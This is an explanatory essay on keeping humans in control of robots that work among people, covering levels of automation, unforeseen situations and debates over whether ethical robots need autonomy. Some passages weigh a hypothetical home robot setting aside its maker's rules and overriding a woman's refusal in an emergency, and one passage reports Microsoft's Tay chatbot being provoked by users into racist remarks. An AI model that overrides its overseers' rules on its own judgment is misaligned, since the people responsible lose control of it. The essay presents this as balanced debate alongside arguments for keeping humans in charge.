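# Human control of robots that work among people, and whether ethical action requires autonomy

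## Robots among people and the ways of keeping a human in control

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a car, a mechanical arm or a humanoid robot. These machines already deliver packages, guard public spaces and care for people in elder-care homes, according to Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) in *Embodied AI*. Most of them operate under rules that let a person approve, correct or stop what they do. People disagree about whether such rules can work outside the factory. Some argue that a robot cannot behave acceptably in unforeseen situations unless it makes many decisions itself. Others answer that a person should decide in exactly those situations, or that robots should not be used in them.

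Perlo and colleagues concede that the term "embodied AI" is partly marketing, a way to set new products apart from ordinary robotics. The term still marks a real difference. A classical factory robot repeats a programmed sequence in a space that engineers have arranged around it, and its safety comes largely from keeping people away. *How automation level influences moral decisions of humans collaborating with industrial robots* describes four levels of closeness between workers and robots. At the lowest, the robot has its own zone and stops as soon as a worker enters it. The second level adds a shared zone where the robot slows down. At the third, the robot and worker hand parts directly to each other, and at the fourth they work together with physical contact. A robot at the lowest level only needs to detect whether someone is in its zone. A robot that helps people out of chairs can't rely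 on stopping whenever someone is close, because it has to touch them to do its job.

*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a congress of the vehicle engineering association SAE, distinguishes automation, which follows set sequences in orderly surroundings, from machines that must interpret their surroundings and choose what to do. In a typical design, perception software interprets sensor data, planning software works out possible actions, control software carries out the movement, and a monitor checks for faults. An error at any of these stages can injure someone. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that has no mechanical fault but puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict what will happen next.

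A robot's looks are a poor guide to how much it does by itself. A humanoid has the human body plan, while an android also has a skin-like covering and human features. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (Baraka, Alves-Oliveira and Ribeiro, 2019) describes several human lookalikes, including Geminoid HI-4, a double of the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. A person operates it by remote control.

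Imagine a simpler robot in the home of an elderly woman who lives alone. It fetches things, reminds her to take her medicines and steadies her when she stands up. Its maker has given it two firm rules. It may not open the front door at night, and it may not hold her without her consent. A remote operator, whom the robot reaches over the internet, must approve any exception. Both rules are sensible, because a locked door keeps strangers out and few people would want a robot's software to determine when it grabs them.

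### Two meanings of autonomy

When roboticists call a robot autonomous, they mean that it has operational autonomy, the ability to do its work without someone stepping in. Baraka and colleagues define a social robot's autonomy as the extent to which it can operate in its tasks "without external intervention". They deliberately chose "intervention" over "interaction", because a robot can talk with people all day without losing any autonomy. They also point out that a traditional manufacturing machine can be fully autonomous with very little intelligence.

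The standard for calling a robot fully autonomous can be surprisingly low. Maure and Bruno (2025), in *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, reviewed 70 studies of robots that help people through social contact, and classed a robot as fully autonomous if it handled all its own sensing and acting. A robot that ran only on handwritten scripts could qualify, as could a home robot that users told to fetch food or clean, since it carried out each step unaided. By that measure, 68.6% of the studies used fully autonomous robots, though the search terms favoured systems with some autonomy.

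Philosophers usually use "autonomy" in a far more demanding sense, to mean governing oneself by reasons one understands and endorses. They require this moral autonomy of a person whom others can hold responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, quote Gerald Dworkin, who defines autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's own desires and either identify with them or change them. They try to imagine a robot that got bored with factory work and took up mathematics. In their view, operational autonomy has no bearing on moral responsibility. They also argue that even a conscious, feeling, reflective robot might lack moral autonomy, because engineers gave it its values. This argument relies on Alfred Mele's theory that an agent's history matters to its autonomy, and one can reject that theory and still distinguish operational from moral autonomy.

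Giving a robot more autonomy in the engineers' sense does not automatically give it autonomy in the philosophers' sense. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, draws on Margaret Boden's proposal to measure autonomy on three scales: how far an agent's own experience has shaped its behaviour, how far that behaviour comes from within the agent rather than from outside design, and how far the agent can reflect on its own mechanisms and change them. A robot could score high for learning and near zero for reflection. Wheeler doubts that high scores on all three would make an agent fully autonomous, because it would also need to form and revise its own life-plan.

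Confusing the two meanings of "autonomy" produces bad arguments in both directions. Someone might argue that ethical action requires autonomy, that this robot is autonomous, and that it can therefore act ethically, but this uses "autonomy" in one sense and "autonomous" in another. Someone else might argue that robots must never act without permission because they are not moral agents. An airbag is not a moral agent either, yet people want it to deploy without their approval. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, lists airbags and pacemakers among the devices that leave no time for a person to intervene.

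Most of the dispute about robots among people concerns cases between these two extremes. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* distinguishes self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, from self-directedness, the ability to choose one's own goals. The home robot doesn't choose its goals, since people told it to keep the door shut and to keep the woman safe. But if those instructions conflict, something has to choose between them. A robot that makes this choice exercises more discretion than one that fetches a cup unaided, though that doesn't make it a person. From here on, "autonomy" by itself means the operational kind.

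### How a person can stay in control

Teleoperation gives a person the most direct control over a robot, because an operator directs every movement of its arms and wheels from a distance. This requires constant attention. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* notes that a fully teleoperated robot needs someone throughout the task, whereas a delivery robot can take orders at intervals and work on its own in between.

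In another arrangement, the robot controls its own movements but needs the operator's approval before each act, or at least before each sensitive one. Engineers call this having a human in the loop. For example, if the doorbell rings at eleven at night, the robot sends the operator a picture of the caller and keeps the door shut until the operator agrees to open it.

With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The same robot might announce that it will open the door in ten seconds unless the operator objects. An attentive operator would let the daughter in and keep the stranger out under either arrangement. But if nobody answers, the robot opens the door, whereas a robot that needed approval would leave it shut.

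Under remote assistance, human control is looser still. The robot controls its own movements throughout and calls for help when it gets stuck, perhaps to ask whether the cloud in the kitchen is smoke or steam. Today's robotaxis and home humanoids use various mixtures of these methods. Baraka and colleagues recommend a related principle, "symbiotic autonomy", under which people and robots make up for each other's limits. If no help arrives, the robot needs a fallback, normally a safe stop, in which it halts or, if it is a car, pulls over. The car industry calls this a "minimal risk condition".

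Finally, people can let the robot act and examine the record afterwards. Shneiderman compares such audit trails to the flight data recorders of civil aviation and wants organisations to review near misses as well as failures. A review can change how the robot behaves later, but it helps the woman in the house only if the designers were more careful because they expected it.

People also exercise control in advance. Someone at the company decided months earlier that the robot must not open the door. The company also chose the robot's operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which it is approved. A robot with no live link to anyone may still be following human decisions closely, but the people who made them don't know what is happening tonight.

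### Control by degrees

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, gave engineers a ten-level scale for these arrangements. At level 1 the computer gives the person no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a shortlist, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up, it acts without waiting for approval or a veto. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only when asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

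Of the steps on the ten-level scale, the one from 5 to 6 matters most for the home robot, because it determines what happens to the door when the operator doesn't respond. Remote assistance has no level of its own, because a robot that works alone until it encounters a problem it can't resolve, and then requests permission, moves up and down the scale.

A single number also does not show which part of a task the computer does. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split tasks into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. The home robot smells smoke and works out on its own that there may be a fire, and its motors can turn a door handle, but its maker does not let it decide what to do.

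In Maure and Bruno's review, 17.1% of the studies used a robot that did at least one kind of sensing or acting by itself and left at least one to a person. The robot system handled vision in 48.6% of the studies and a human handled it in 24.3%, while the robots always handled touch themselves. In medicine, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting separately what a robot can execute, what the software may recommend, how far the work can proceed without input, and who approves high-risk actions or overrides the system.

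Shneiderman's more basic complaint is that the ten levels make every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He thinks good design can deliver a lot of both, and cites surgical robots that let a surgeon cut more precisely than an unaided hand could. That seems right for tools whose user is present and attentive, but less obviously right for a robot alone with a frail person at night, when nobody is operating it. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the levels. They are still useful here because they let us ask which acts are autonomous, at which stage, and what happens if no person replies, rather than whether the robot as a whole is autonomous.

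### Situations nobody planned for

A situation is unanticipated if neither the designers' rules nor the robot's training and testing determined what the robot should do in it. This does not depend on how rare the situation is. A house fire is rare, but a robot with a tested fire routine is prepared for the kind of fire its designers had in mind. Li and colleagues report that engineers cannot feasibly list every scenario in advance for machines in open settings, so some gaps will remain however long the list grows. There are different kinds of gaps, and a remedy for one kind may do little for another.

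Sometimes a robot meets an object or event it does not recognise. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) catalogues difficult situations for self-driving cars, including things the perception software has never encountered. In a home, the unfamiliar object might be a patient hoist that the district nurse left in the hallway. More training data should help with cases like this.

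In other cases the robot recognises everything it sees but still misreads the situation, because the context has changed what a familiar thing means. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) gives the examples of traffic lights being carried on a truck and a stop sign printed on a billboard. These are ordinary objects in unusual settings, and a human driver would usually understand them at once. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* describes a driver who comes out of the Channel Tunnel to find everyone driving on the left. A home robot faces a similar problem when it sees a woman lying on the floor, who may have fallen or may be doing her physiotherapy exercises.

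Sound rules can also conflict, leaving a robot without an answer even if it perceives everything correctly. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that has to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. They want regulators to require an open ranking of principles, with safety able to override strict legal compliance. A ranking settles many conflicts, but fewer when the robot must first judge which course is safer or when both rules protect the same person.

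### Smoke at night

One night the home robot detects smoke while the connection to its operator is down. The woman is in bed, frightened and half awake, and tells it to leave her alone. To get her out, the robot would have to open the front door and probably take hold of her. Its rules forbid both unless the operator grants an exception.

A competent maker would surely add a rule that the robot opens the door when there is smoke, and that rule would save lives. But if the smoke is coming from the landing outside, opening the door lets it in. The smoke may also come from a pan of burnt milk, and then the robot has unlocked the house in the middle of the night and dragged a frightened woman from her bed for no good reason. The maker can write rules for those cases too, but at some point the robot has to work out which case it is in, and then either act on its conclusion or wait for a person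 who may not come.

To behave ethically among people, does a robot need the authority to decide for itself how to act, or is human control enough? There are four main answers.

- **Ethical action requires autonomy.** The robot needs room to set a rule aside, because neither a rulebook nor a distant operator will cover every night like this one.
- **People must keep the decision.** A person should settle the matter, beforehand or at the time, under what philosophers call "meaningful human control": the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and its acts are traceable to a person who understands it.
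- **Robots should stay out of such settings.** If looking after this woman takes moral judgement, nobody should have left a machine alone with her.
- **Authority should shift with the situation.** The robot defers to its operator while the line works and gains limited emergency powers when it fails.

Measurement will not settle the part of this disagreement that is about values, but much of the disagreement depends on facts: whether an operator watching many robots can answer quickly enough, whether people are safe when a robot stops and waits, and whether a robot can tell burnt milk from a fire.

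## The argument that acting ethically in varied settings requires autonomy

The case for letting the home robot decide for itself on the night of the smoke comes mostly from machine ethics, the study of how machines could behave ethically. In this field, an artificial moral agent is a machine that takes moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. Researchers disagree about much, including whether anyone should use such machines, but together their writings provide an argument with four premises.

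1. Robots that work among people will meet morally significant situations that nobody foresaw.
2. In many of these situations, neither earlier instructions nor a person on call will settle what to do in time.
3. The robot must then choose by its own reading of what matters.
4. Choosing in that way takes considerable autonomy.

If all four are true, a robot cannot behave acceptably in such settings without considerable autonomy. This holds even though a robot can always do nothing, and doing nothing will sometimes turn out well. A robot that does right only when its default happens to suit the situation is not behaving acceptably, just as a night nurse would not be if she stayed in her chair whatever happened.

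Much of the field starts with the freedom of machines and concludes that they need ethics. Rosalind Picard, who leads research on affective computing at MIT, made this point in 1997, and MIT Media Lab's *Teaching robots right from wrong* repeats it: "The greater the freedom of a machine, the more it will need moral standards." Someone could agree with her and conclude that machines should have less freedom. The four premises are meant to show that ethical action requires freedom, so they need separate support.

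In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, argues that robots should have autonomy because they have no other way to master dealing with people.

Even if a robot needs autonomy to act ethically in varied settings, it could use that autonomy badly, and it does not follow that anyone should deploy such a robot. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor writes that a robot might be perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, and she could still reasonably insist on choosing it herself. Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, offers a choice between building moral decision-making into robots and ceasing to develop them for an ever wider range of work. Some critics choose the latter and deny that robots have to enter such settings at all. Alan Winfield, a contributor to *Responses to a Critique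 of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), builds simple ethical robots as a scientific experiment and remains sceptical about using them in the real world.

Defining artificial moral agents as autonomous does not show that a robot needs autonomy to do its job well. Peter Danielson raised this problem in his review of *Moral Machines*, by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The book treats independence from direct human oversight as crucial to being an artificial moral agent, so anyone who sets out to build one has already chosen autonomy. Danielson asks whether the robot's job requires autonomy, and the four premises address that question.

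### Surprises in ordinary use

Few people dispute that robots will meet situations their designers did not foresee. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, illustrates this with products people already use. A cat jumps onto an idle robot vacuum cleaner, which starts up, and the cat sprains its ankle leaping off. A doll that cries realistically makes the toddler holding it cry too. A delivery robot in a warehouse stops abruptly when it detects a worker dashing past, and the worker runs into it.

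Scheutz made these cases up, though he thinks they are likely enough, so they are not evidence of how often such things happen. They illustrate how a precaution can fail outside the context its designers had in mind. Stopping near people is sensible when someone is in the robot's path, but in the warehouse it causes the injury because the person is running just behind the robot. None of these machines registers the harm, so none can learn from it.

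A machine's own design can also make its behavior hard to predict. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) point out in *Why Machine Ethics?* that hundreds of engineers, in different companies and teams, may build the parts of a single system. Perhaps nobody understands the whole system well enough to predict how it will respond to a new combination of inputs.

Malle argues that people evolved to be creative and adaptable, which makes their behaviour much harder to predict than that of other animals. A robot that teaches a child or cares for a patient has to watch how the person reacts to small changes and adjust what it does, and its makers can't script those adjustments.

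Even ordinary situations can matter morally. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, describe one in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*. Two residents of an assisted-living home want the television remote at the same time to watch different programmes. The robot gives it to the resident who missed out the day before and explains its decision to the other.

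Once someone has described an example of this kind, a designer can write a rule for it. A vacuum cleaner could check for extra weight before it starts, and a robot could keep a rota for the remote. No single example can therefore establish that unforeseen situations will keep arising. Engineers' experience with open settings supports that claim better. Li and colleagues report that listing every scenario in advance is not feasible in these settings.

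### Why another rule or a phone call may not be enough

The argument's claim that instructions and supervisors will often both fail is harder to defend. Scheutz addresses instructions by working through what happens when an engineer tries to fix a robot's behaviour one rule at a time.

Suppose the robot has a rule to perform some action in a certain situation, and the action turns out to be wrong there. The engineer adds a list of forbidden actions for the robot to check before moving. Now the robot does nothing, which may also be wrong, so the engineer adds inaction to the list. The robot then does something else, which may be no better. In a tidier design, the robot picks the best available action that is not forbidden. But sometimes every option is forbidden, including doing nothing. The robot then has no action to pick and stands still by default, which its rules forbid.

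The engineer could let the robot fall back on whichever action scores highest on its usual measure of usefulness. That measure doesn't include how serious a wrong is, so the engineer has to add moral values to it. Scheutz imagines a robot that finds a badly wounded person and can either carry them to hospital or call for help and wait. Even if the moral values stayed the same, giving more weight to saving energy could make the robot wait instead of carrying the person, though hardly anyone would think battery charge should decide this. He adds that the robot may not know how much harm each option would do, and that finding out could take too long or itself cause harm.

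This suggests that a long enough series of repairs turns the rulebook into a system for weighing considerations against one another, which the rules were supposed to make unnecessary. It doesn't prove that no rulebook could work.

Scheutz describes a care robot that looks after a largely immobile patient at home and must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. One morning the patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot has information that the drug would be safe, but the wireless connection is down and it repeatedly fails to reach the supervisor. It can either break the rule or leave the patient in pain for no medical reason. Scheutz thinks a human carer would consider how bad the pain was and whether they could justify breaking the rule to the supervisor afterwards.

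A designer could write an exception for this too, allowing one dose of a named drug if the line has been down for ten minutes. That would be a good exception for painkillers, but it wouldn't cover a patient who asks the robot to turn her when her care plan says she must not move.

Even a supervisor who can be reached may not have time to consider a decision. Ben Byford, another contributor to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, argues that in many fields decisions come too fast and involve too much data for a person to give them real thought. He cites self-driving cars as the obvious example.

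None of these authors counts how often instructions and supervisors fail together, so the claim that this happens in "many" situations rests on examples and plausibility. This is also the part of the argument that spending could most easily weaken, since a company can install a second connection or hire more operators. If it did both, the argument would apply to fewer situations, but it would still apply to those that develop faster than anyone can respond.

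### What the robot would have to do

When nothing else determines what to do, the robot has to work out for itself which features of the situation matter and how much. The Andersons have built a small working example. They accept that programmers can't anticipate every decision, and they think banning robots from anything ethically sensitive would prevent much of the good that robots could do. They therefore give the robot a principle it can apply to new cases.

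The Andersons' test case was a robot that reminds patients to take medicine. It has three duties: to help the patient benefit from the drug, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the patient's right to refuse. Any of these can sometimes override another. The Andersons gave a learning program a set of cases in which people had already judged what was right, and the program drew a general principle from them. Under this principle, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.

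They then programmed the principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot. An overseer, typically a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how long it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to be lost. The robot uses these figures to calculate how well it is meeting each duty as time passes. It reminds the patient once its duties, on balance, favour a reminder, and it e-mails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

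According to Scientific American, the robot can choose among only a few options, such as repeating a reminder or accepting a refusal. But it can handle combinations of drug and delay for which its makers wrote no specific rule, which is a modest case of judgement carrying over to new situations. It also depends on a doctor to specify how bad the harm could be. In a house filling with smoke, it would have to estimate the harm without a doctor's figures.

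A robot does not have to reason from principles to do this. In a discussion published with Allen in *The Future of Moral Machines*, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy says people want a machine that responds appropriately to complex and novel situations, as a wise person would. A slight difference between two situations can change what is appropriate, and Dancy doubts that any rule can specify when. He compares judging what is appropriate to judging negligence, which juries can recognise case by case without general criteria. Allen agrees that no higher principle settles every conflict between rules of thumb, but thinks such rules still point to things that might matter. The four premises are compatible with either answer to whether ethics can be put into rules at all.

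Malle and Scheutz describe the abilities a morally competent robot would need. It must first recognise that a situation is morally charged. It needs a theory of mind, which is the ability to infer people's beliefs, desires and feelings. It also needs to know many social and moral norms, where each applies, and when one gives way to another. Malle thinks a robot could learn norms much as children do, by observing what people regularly do and how strongly they react to a breach, and by being told. The norms must then constrain the robot's planning so that it acts on what it knows to be right.

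Scheutz adds noticing when every available option is wrong, choosing the least bad one before time runs out, and giving reasons for it afterwards. He admits that nobody yet knows exactly what human moral competence consists of, but thinks robots are arriving too quickly for engineers to wait until psychologists find out.

### How much autonomy this takes

A fire door that closes by itself when the alarm sounds needs no human intervention, but few people would call it very autonomous, since it can do only one thing. Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, make the same point about Baxter, an industrial robot that repeats a few specific tasks and can't handle unpredictable situations. They divide a robot's processing into five stages: obtaining information, analysing it, generating possible actions, selecting one, and carrying it out. They argue that ethical agency depends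 on generating and selecting actions, and that it therefore requires autonomy, because an agent that doesn't select anything has not made an ethical choice.

By that measure, the care robot with no connection exercises considerable autonomy. It has several options, its designers did not choose among them for this situation, and the consequences for the patient are serious.

Wallach and Allen describe technology along two axes, according to a profile of Wallach in Yale Scientific. Autonomy is what the technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity is what information it can use in deciding. A hammer has neither. A thermostat has a little autonomy because it can turn on a furnace, but it responds only to temperature, not to anything ethical.

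A machine can have either the power to act or the ability to take account of ethical considerations without having the other. *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) describes software that advises medical staff on obtaining informed consent. The software takes account of ethical considerations but has no power to act on them. Scheutz's vacuum cleaner can move about the house and hurt the cat, but it takes no account of ethical considerations. Picard's remark amounts to a warning against more powerful machines of this second kind.

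Wallach uses the term "operational morality" for machines with low autonomy and low sensitivity. Designers can foresee the situations these machines will face and program the responses, so the moral significance of what the machine does lies entirely with people. A robot with a programmed response to a patient who refuses medicine has operational morality. As autonomy and sensitivity increase, there are more possible courses of action than designers can settle beforehand, and the machine needs functional morality, the capacity to assess moral challenges and respond to them itself. Full moral agency, the kind adult humans have, requires still more of both.

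Moor draws similar distinctions based on how ethics enters a machine. An ethical impact agent merely has effects that matter ethically, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its design, like a cash machine that gives out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant information in a variety of situations and work out a reasonable course when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentions and free will. The home robot with its locked door is an implicit ethical agent, but according to the argument, it would have to be an explicit one on some nights. That step may be smaller than it sounds, because Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that implicit and explicit agents sometimes differ only in degree.

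This argument doesn't require moral autonomy in the philosophers' sense. Allen and colleagues set aside whether a machine could be genuinely ethical and ask only how to get it to act as if it were. Dancy says the machines he has in mind would act independently, which he distinguishes from acting autonomously. Torrance's *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?* sets out a view on which a robot without consciousness could still have duties to people, because it has operational autonomy and makes important decisions. The Andersons don't go that far. They think machines lack what it takes to be morally responsible, and they welcome this because they want the blame to fall on designers and builders.

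### The home robot and the smoke

A situation can be unforeseen even when somebody foresaw every part of it separately. The home robot's maker had probably thought about smoke, about lost connections and about a woman who wants to be left alone, but nobody had thought through the combination of all three that occurred on the night of the smoke.

Neither the robot's rules nor its operator can determine what it should do. Waiting would be reasonable if the connection were likely to return before the smoke got worse, but the robot cannot know that it will. With a second connection, a person might have made the decision in thirty seconds, so the argument depends on there being times when no person can.

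The robot therefore has to judge how much weight to give her refusal, which counts for a great deal if she understands the danger and for much less if she is half asleep and hasn't noticed the smoke. It also has milder options than opening the door or taking hold of her: it can turn on the lights, tell her loudly what it has detected, and check the kitchen. It should try these first, since they might be enough. The Andersons' principle also implies that the robot should challenge her refusal, because she could come to harm if the robot accepted it. But in their experiment a challenge meant another reminder or an e-mail, and the principle does not settle whether it could include taking her by the arm.

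If the milder steps fail and the robot unlocks the door, or gets her up against her stated wishes, it has acted without waiting for approval or a veto. That is at least level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. The robot has also set aside a rule and possibly a refusal, which is a lot of authority for a machine whose job is to fetch household items.

### Would narrow discretion be enough?

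A sceptic could accept all of this and still think "considerable" an exaggeration. Machine ethicists themselves often want to limit what moral machines may decide. Adam Poulsen, in Poulsen and colleagues, proposes "limited moral freedom" for care robots, which would make ethical decisions only within predetermined situations. He doubts that a surgical robot should make any, because changing course mid-operation could injure the patient. The Andersons would not let a machine decide alone when ethicists disagree. Even Malle, whose case for autonomy rests on how unpredictable people are, expects robots to have specific roles in limited contexts, so that one trained for a senior home need not know how to behave in a kindergarten. If a few permitted choices in a few familiar settings are enough for a robot to act ethically, the conclusion is much less interesting than it first appeared.

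The best reply is that a maker can limit a robot's discretion in two ways, only one of which helps in situations nobody foresaw. Poulsen limits the situations in which the robot has discretion. This suits his main purpose of letting a robot adapt its care to what a particular patient values, but a maker can't specify a situation that nobody foresaw. Allen and colleagues call the same limitation "bounded morality", in which the machine behaves inoffensively as long as events fit the constraints its designers predicted.

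A maker could limit the robot's actions instead. The home robot might be allowed to unlock the door, sound an alarm and help the woman to her feet in any emergency it recognises, but never to carry her or lock her in. Railways do something similar with passengers, who get a single emergency handle and have to judge for themselves what counts as an emergency. The passenger can do only one thing, but the range of situations that might require it is open-ended, and a bad decision can do serious harm.

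The objection narrows the conclusion. The argument supports giving a robot a few powers that it may use across an open-ended range of situations, but not a general freedom to do whatever it thinks best. For some robots, perhaps including Poulsen's surgical one, the argument supports no moral discretion at all. But whether to override a frightened woman's refusal is a serious decision to leave to a machine, even if the machine has only two options.

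### Autonomy creates surprises of its own

The other, more troubling objection is that adding autonomy may produce more of the unforeseen situations it is meant to handle. Alaieri and Vellino, who hold that ethical agency requires autonomy, also warn that when a robot learns from experience, its behavior becomes harder to predict and explain. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that adapted to what Twitter users wrote to it. Users soon provoked it into making racist and sexist remarks that its programmers had not expected. Scheutz concedes that learning leaves designers with even less control.

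Letting the robot make exceptions also changes what other people can expect and do. As long as the home robot never opens the door at night, the woman and her neighbours can rely on that. Once it may open the door in an emergency, a burglar has a reason to fake a fire by blowing smoke through the letterbox. The maker then has to plan for fake emergencies, which did not matter under the old rule.

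A robot could have a good deal of discretion without being able to change how it judges. The Andersons' robot judges cases its makers never listed, but the learning happens while they design the software, and the principle stays fixed once the robot is in use. The robot can't drift as Tay did, and it can cite the principle when someone asks why it acted.

Malle answers that human behaviour is complex and variable, yet people find each other reasonably predictable because they can infer what others want and because they share norms. People can't say exactly what a good neighbour will do if she smells smoke, but they can be fairly sure she will try to make sure everyone is safe. A robot that shared those norms might be predictable in the same way. Scheutz's warehouse robot, by contrast, followed its rule exactly and still surprised the worker. Passers-by may find a robot's rule hard to guess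 even if an engineer can state it simply.

This works only if the robot shares the norms. A robot that shared most of them could be worse than a plainly mechanical one, because people would come to trust it and be unprepared when it violated a norm it didn't share. Moor recommends testing a robot's competence by asking it to justify its decisions and judging whether its reasons are as good as a sensible person's. That would catch some failures, but a robot might give good reasons in a test and still act badly when working in someone's kitchen.

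Alaieri and Vellino propose a hybrid in which fixed rules would predictably prevent catastrophic mistakes, and the robot could weigh consequences and learn within those rules. This is probably the most defensible design, but it retains a smaller version of the original problem, because any fixed rule may sometimes need to be broken. If the maker programs an absolute rule against holding the woman without her consent, she can count on the robot to follow it, but one night the rule may stop the robot from getting her out. Whether the rule is worth that risk depends on how often the robot would judge such cases well or badly without it, and neither the Andersons' experiment nor Alaieri and Vellino's proposal gives those figures.

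## The argument that people must keep the decision

Nobody knows how often a home robot would judge well if its maker let it set rules aside, which is one reason to leave such decisions to people. On this view, a robot may fetch, carry and clean by itself, but a person must have authority over any act that could seriously affect someone's life, body or freedom, such as opening the front door at night or taking hold of a frightened woman.

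*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) sets out a strict version of this argument. It would let software decide routine, low-risk matters alone and propose decisions under human supervision when the risk is moderate. In high-risk work, such as robotic surgery, the software would only support a person, who makes the final decision. That decision must also take effect. For example, a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic program must be able to change its conclusion without the program overriding her.

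Supporters of human authority argue that machine judgement calls for caution, that people have obligations to those a decision affects, and that someone must answer for harm. Better robots would weaken the first argument, but not obviously the other two.

### Caution and respect

If nobody has shown that a robot can tell a house fire from burnt milk, a maker that lets it act on its own conclusion risks someone else's safety. Operators make mistakes too, but people have long experience with human error and know how to train, question and dismiss operators. This reason for leaving the decision to an operator no longer applies to any act that a robot has been shown to handle better. It also assumes that waiting for the operator is not more dangerous than letting the robot act.

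The argument from respect does not depend on how well machines perform. Sparrow (2007), writing about war in *Killer Robots*, argues that an army owes even its enemies a person who accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who that person is and what the reasons were. In his view, an army that can't offer this treats its enemies like vermin.

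A home robot rarely makes life-or-death decisions, but the argument also applies to smaller harms. If the robot pulls the woman out of bed against her will and bruises her arm, she can reasonably ask who thought that was justified. A log entry showing that a smoke reading passed a threshold would explain what happened, but it wouldn't show that anyone had considered her.

Some people hold that machine control over life and death is wrong in principle, however advanced the machine. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) names the Holy See among them. Pope Leo XIV said something similar on October 30, 2026, when he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. According to Catholic World News, he also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human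 responsibility. Because he included freedom, his argument also applies to the home robot, which restricts someone's freedom when it holds her, even if it saves her.

A principle this broad seems to rule out even airbags. Its defenders can reply that an airbag requires no judgment when it goes off, because engineers decided long ago that a crash of a certain force should trigger it. The home robot would have to weigh a woman's refusal against a danger it has only partly identified, and the defenders want a person to do that weighing.

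This argument leaves open which person should decide. The robot's rules give authority to the operator, but the woman is also a person, and she has told the robot to leave her alone. If the point is to respect people, her decision should normally count for more than a stranger's. The operator's claim to decide rests on knowing about a danger that she may have missed, so an operator who can't see into the house has very little claim.

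### The responsibility gap

A more intricate argument rests on the need for someone to answer for harm. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. He starts from the principle that it is just to hold people responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives.

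Ordinary machines fit this principle because the operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by specifying what the machine will do. For a candle, common expectations serve as the manual. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects that.

A machine that learns while it works upsets this arrangement. Its maker wrote the learning procedure, but the machine's later behaviour also depends on where it is used. Learning by trial and error makes some mistakes unavoidable, since the machine finds better behaviour partly by trying worse behaviour. The maker therefore can't predict what it will do in a particular home, and the user can't look it up. Neither had the control that responsibility requires, so Matthias concludes that neither can justly be blamed.

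He imagines this happening with an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The robot learns that galloping makes its battery last longer. It gallops around the apartment, collides with a small child and injures him. The maker never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy.

Sparrow reaches a similar result by considering each candidate for blame. In his example, an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If the weapon has also learned from experience, blaming them begins to resemble blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon into battle, much as an officer does when firing long-range artillery. But if the weapon really chose the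 target, punishing the officer means punishing him for a choice he did not control.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer in a way that moves people to sympathy or remorse, and he doubts that machines ever will. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to be held responsible. Since someone must be answerable for deaths in war, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

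Much of this depends on what the philosophers mean by autonomy. Sparrow has in mind machines that form and revise their own aims, and he grants that existing autonomous weapons are comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. His reason for excusing the maker is much weaker for a robot that pursues only the aims its maker gave it, even if it can work for hours without help. Matthias's argument applies more widely because it requires only that the machine learns and is unpredictable, but it has little force against a robot like the Andersons', which applies a fixed, readable principle once it is in use.

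### Whether makers, owners and firms can answer for it

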